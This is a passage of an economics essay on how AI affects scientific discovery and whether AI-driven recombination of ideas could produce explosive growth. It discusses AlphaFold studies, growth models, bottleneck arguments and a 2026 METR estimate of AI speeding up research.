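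Laboratories kept determining protein shapes by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold began predicting them. The predictions gave researchers a starting point for interpreting X-ray data. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), researchers eventually used AlphaFold this way for more than half of the new structures that had no close relative with a known shape. This fits the view that prediction and testing are complements, although Hill and Stein caution that specialists may prefer to keep doing the experiments they trained for.

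Basic research on proteins with no previously known shape rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on proteins whose shape was already known. But Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to these proteins. Their estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists need to do more basic research on these proteins before anyone can use them as drug targets. If so, AlphaFold2 removed one bottleneck, and early drug research is now limited by the need for that basic research.

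Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, are less encouraging about the direction of research. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, they estimate that AlphaFold2 increased new laboratory structures by 41% and follow-up structures of already studied proteins by 64%. It did not increase the number of first structures of unsolved proteins, and those that laboratories did produce were mostly of proteins similar to solved ones.

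Both findings can be right, because Hill and Stein's increase is in papers about what proteins do, while Mohnen and Gans count laboratory structures. Biologists may be using predicted shapes to study unfamiliar proteins while structure laboratories concentrate on familiar ones. Hill and Stein also cite Qian's finding that structural biologists have moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, which is harder to reconcile with the 41% increase.

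Mohnen and Gans also worry that laboratories will run too few of the experiments that would help later AI systems learn. A laboratory that studies a protein unlike those already studied pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit of the better predictions that follow. The owner of a single self-driving laboratory would have a reason to run such informative tests, but no one laboratory has enough reason to run them for a whole field.

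### Nearby or distant combinations

A similar narrowing appears in science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 42 million articles (reported in Brown, 2026, *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*). They found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, but the range of topics is 4.63% narrower (cited in Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026, *Bridging Distant Ideas*). Some of the difference in output may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

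One explanation for the narrowing is that AI works best where there is plenty of data, which draws researchers towards well-explored subjects. Bazzichi and colleagues propose another, based on competition. In their model, each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger advances. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it.

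AI makes distant combinations relatively easier, which encourages firms to attempt them. But it also helps every rival, so monopolies end sooner. A firm that finds a distant combination loses its monopoly even sooner, because the discovery opens a new area and attracts more competitors. The faster innovation already is, the more this effect discourages firms from trying distant combinations. In this model, AI would never shift research towards nearby ideas if distant combinations opened no more opportunities for rivals than nearby ones.

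In Bazzichi and colleagues' main simulation, firms choose increasingly distant combinations until AI does about 80% of research tasks, then start to choose closer ones. Knowledge growth keeps speeding up throughout, because more frequent innovations make up for smaller ones. With other parameter values, firms start choosing closer combinations at about 25%, and knowledge growth starts to slow once AI does more than about 70% of the tasks. These percentages are not forecasts, because the parameter values are illustrative and were not estimated from data.

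They also show that, with AI use and the number of research firms held fixed, firms choose combinations that are closer together than would be best for society whenever an innovation adds less than about 172% to the stock of knowledge. Practically any real innovation meets that condition. Firms consider the rivals that a new area will attract, but not the benefits that those rivals' discoveries will bring to everyone else.

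## Would AI-driven recombination produce explosive growth?

Growth is explosive, in the usual definition, when world output rises by more than 30% a year, fast enough to double in under three years. The argument that AI could produce it through recombination has four steps:

1. Combinations of ideas do not run out, because every new idea adds more of them.
2. Processing capacity therefore limits growth.
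3. AI turns processing capacity into something people can buy and copy, like chips and software.
4. Higher output then pays for more processing, which yields more ideas and still higher output, so growth feeds on itself.

Weitzman's model supports the first two steps. It also contains a loop like the one in the fourth step, but that loop accelerates growth only if the cost of a usable idea keeps falling. If the cost stays constant, growth continues at a constant rate.

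Cheaper processing of ideas raises the long-run growth rate, but less than proportionally. When capital earns a third of income, doubling the ideas gained per dollar of research multiplies long-run growth by about 1.6. Raising growth from 2% to 30% a year would take a 58-fold increase in ideas per dollar, and growth would then stay at 30%.

The third step could also affect growth through the size of the workforce, L, which is another term in Weitzman's formula. If AI systems could do all the work that people do, a richer economy could build more workers, and each doubling of L would multiply the growth rate by another 1.6. Growth would then rise without bound. But this relies on the link between scale and growth that Charles Jones could not find in the historical record. It also requires AI that can replace workers throughout the economy, a much greater capability than selecting and testing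 combinations.

### If the ability to search never fades

The economist William Nordhaus concluded in 2015 that rapid progress in computing was very unlikely to cause runaway growth, because computing products do not substitute well enough for the other things people buy and use. Agrawal and colleagues suggest another route, in which AI changes how quickly researchers find ideas in many fields at once.

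Their 2018 formula shows how this could happen. With a fixed number of researchers, counted as one unit, the stock of ideas grows at the rate

growth = β · [2^(θ·A^φ) − 1] / (θ·A)

where, as before, β is the general discovery rate, θ the ability to search and A^φ the number of ideas a researcher can access. The top of the fraction grows exponentially with the number of accessible ideas, while the bottom grows only in proportion to A. At first the growth rate falls, much as it does in Charles Jones's model with a constant number of researchers. If θ stays above zero, the exponential eventually wins.

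The table uses φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1. The last two columns use β = 0.2, so that the stock initially grows at 2% a year.

| Stock of ideas | Accessible ideas | Growth rate | Growth rate if β = 0.2 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.100β | 2.0% | 0 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.075β | 1.5% | 82 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0.124β | 2.5% | 192 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.02β | 20% | 220 |

The stock of ideas would become infinite in about year 221. Growth would slow for the first century and stay at or below its starting rate for about 175 years, so nobody could have predicted the explosion from the growth figures alone. A smaller θ only postpones the explosion. The growth rate starts to rise when the stock reaches about 530 ideas if θ is 0.1, and about 53,000 if θ is 0.01.

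Only the assumption that θ falls to zero rules out unbounded growth. Agrawal and colleagues point out that such growth would break any reasonable growth model and the normal working of a real economy. That is a good reason to distrust the result, but not evidence that search tools get weaker.

The assumption also has to be stronger than stated. If θ equals 1 divided by the fourth root of A, it falls towards zero, from 0.2 at 625 ideas to 0.1 at 10,000 and 0.05 at 160,000. Yet the growth rate rises from 0.25β to 1.02β to 131β. To prevent an explosion, θ has to fall about as fast as the number of accessible ideas rises, roughly halving each time that number doubles.

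Weitzman's limit gives a better reason to doubt explosive growth. In the table, researchers find 2 new ideas a year when the stock is 100 and about 2,050 a year when it is 10,000. The formula leaves out the cost of developing and testing them, and however good prediction becomes, somebody still has to develop every idea that works. If output and the research budget rise in step with the stock, the budget grows a hundredfold while the number of new ideas a year grows about a thousandfold. The economy can afford this only if the cost of each idea falls to a tenth, and the cost would then have to keep falling faster and faster.

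### Too many combinations to list

The size of the search space might seem to justify the assumption about θ. Just 266 ideas have 2^266, or about 10^80, possible combinations. That is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and too many for any computer to list.

A predictive model doesn't have to list every combination of ideas if their values follow a pattern it can learn. Suppose there are 266 ideas, which can form about 10^80 combinations, and each idea adds a fixed amount to the value of any combination that includes it. Then 266 numbers describe the value of every combination, and the best one includes every idea with a positive number. If pairs of ideas also affect each other, the model needs another 35,245 numbers, and if triples do too, it needs about 3.1 million more, which is still far fewer than 10^80.

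At the other extreme, each combination's value is unrelated to any other's. Past data would then be no help, and researchers could only test combinations one by one. Agrawal and colleagues use Kauffman's work to describe the range between these extremes. The space is more "rugged" and harder to search when each idea's contribution depends on more of the other ideas.

So whether θ must fall depends on how much structure a field has and whether new ideas bring interactions that are harder to learn, much more than on the number of combinations. Learning the structure also takes data. In a laboratory science, much of that data comes from experiments, so a field with complicated interactions may need a lot of processing capacity before prediction becomes useful.

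### Weak links

Many economists doubt explosive growth for a different reason. They expect bottlenecks, which are necessary steps that improve slowly, to limit the whole process however fast the other steps become. Tom Davidson raised the possibility of explosive growth from AI in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The economist Benjamin Jones, one of the report's reviewers, developed the bottleneck objection in a 2025 paper. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise it, research steps that are hard to improve will limit how much AI can raise the output of ideas.

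Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the objection for the whole economy. They treat production as a set of essential tasks, which they call weak links. They set σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, at 0.3. When σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and when it is 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited.

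Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US output, so automating it perfectly would raise total output by less than 1%. Perfectly automating cognitive work worth a third of output would raise total output by less than a fifth. These results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ were 0.5, automating that cognitive work would raise output by 50%, and if σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

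The gains are larger when workers can move to the tasks that machines cannot yet do. If the shares of income going to capital and labour are stable, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that

growth in income per person = improvement in people's own productivity + 1.43 × the rate at which the remaining human tasks disappear

If people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, AI would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year for income per person to grow by 30% a year. In a scenario based on American private business since 1950, the initial rate is 1.7%.

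In the first scenario, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks exist, growth in both scenarios eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

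The historical estimates behind these scenarios are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines in private business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, the difference would be only 0.1 points.

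Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a grid of numbers) almost instantly, but a researcher still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks growth won't speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links like these.

### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

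Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply with a model in which bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion. It is a semi-endogenous growth model, so ideas get harder to find, but it has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Two loops push against the rising difficulty. One is technological: better software, for example, makes AI better at research, including research on software. The other is economic: higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. (By "explosive" they mean that the growth rate keeps rising, not that it passes 30%.)

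A made-up example shows why the loops have to be added together. Suppose AI does all software research, and software that is twice as good makes AI twice as productive at it. If each doubling of quality takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time. When the first doubling takes a year, all later ones happen within the following three years. If each doubling instead takes 2.1 times as much research as the last, the technological loop alone is slightly too weak, and progress slows down. But if each doubling also raises output enough to pay for 10% more computers, research capacity grows 2.2-fold each time, and progress speeds up.

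If people still do some of the research, better software less than doubles research capacity, and either loop can become too weak to produce explosive growth. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the research AI takes over. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

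The third step of the recombination argument is most plausible in software, since an AI system can write a program and test it on a computer. Even the modest-looking 5% for other sectors assumes that faster software research leads to progress there, including in fields that need laboratories, factories or clinical trials.

Jones and Tonetti have a similar condition for growth that feeds on itself. It applies when the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never quite reaches it:

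Φ = [λ/(1−φ)] · [e_L + e_K · s/(1−s)]

The first bracket is the percentage by which 1% more research eventually raises the stock of ideas. It equals one third under the assumed values of λ = 1 and φ = −2. When the stock of ideas grows by 1%, people improve by e_L percent and machines by e_K percent. Capital's share of income, s, is about 36% in the long run. The formula uses s/(1−s) because higher output also pays for more machines.

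If Φ is above 1, each round of feedback is bigger than the last and growth rises without bound. For private business, e_L is 0.5 and e_K is 4.13, so Φ is 0.95. For the computer industry, e_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

At a Φ of 0.95, just below the threshold, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives long-run growth of 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. The economy would take a very long time to get close to that rate. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and a Φ of 0.97 would give 32%, which counts as explosive. The historical estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish between these values of Φ.

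The two papers therefore differ mainly over how soon AI will take over the tasks that people still do. Their theories are closer than their titles suggest. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task, and an explosion in Davidson and colleagues' model also requires automation to outpace the bottlenecks. Neither model counts combinations of ideas. Weitzman's first step, that combinations never run out, removes one possible obstacle to an explosion but doesn't help decide between the two papers.

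### Research speed and productivity in 2026

AI is already speeding up some research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

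METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the test results, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

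American productivity has made no comparable jump. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% within that quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but single quarters vary a lot. In manufacturing the rate was only 0.3%.

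METR's estimate is what we would expect for AI research if the explosive-growth argument were right, but a one-off gain that later fades, like a higher β in Agrawal and colleagues' model, would look the same at first. We can't tell from a single comparison between two periods whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The tasks METR measured mostly have clear answers, so the result may not apply to research where testing is slow or success is hard to judge.

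The productivity figure doesn't settle the question either. It counts against the timing of Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, in which income per person was already growing by 4.2% a year when the simulation began in 2020, but the same acceleration could start later. In their private-business scenario, the path that ends in an explosion looks the same for 75 years as the one that ends in slow growth. Software research could also speed up a great deal before it had much effect on the economy, because most people do other work.

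Repeated measurements would be more informative, especially if they showed a laboratory's speed-up growing without a matching increase in staff and computers. For the economy as a whole, the key measure is the full cost of a usable idea, including testing and development. The case for explosive growth would be much stronger if that cost fell year after year in fields such as drug development, where much of the testing has to happen outside a computer.
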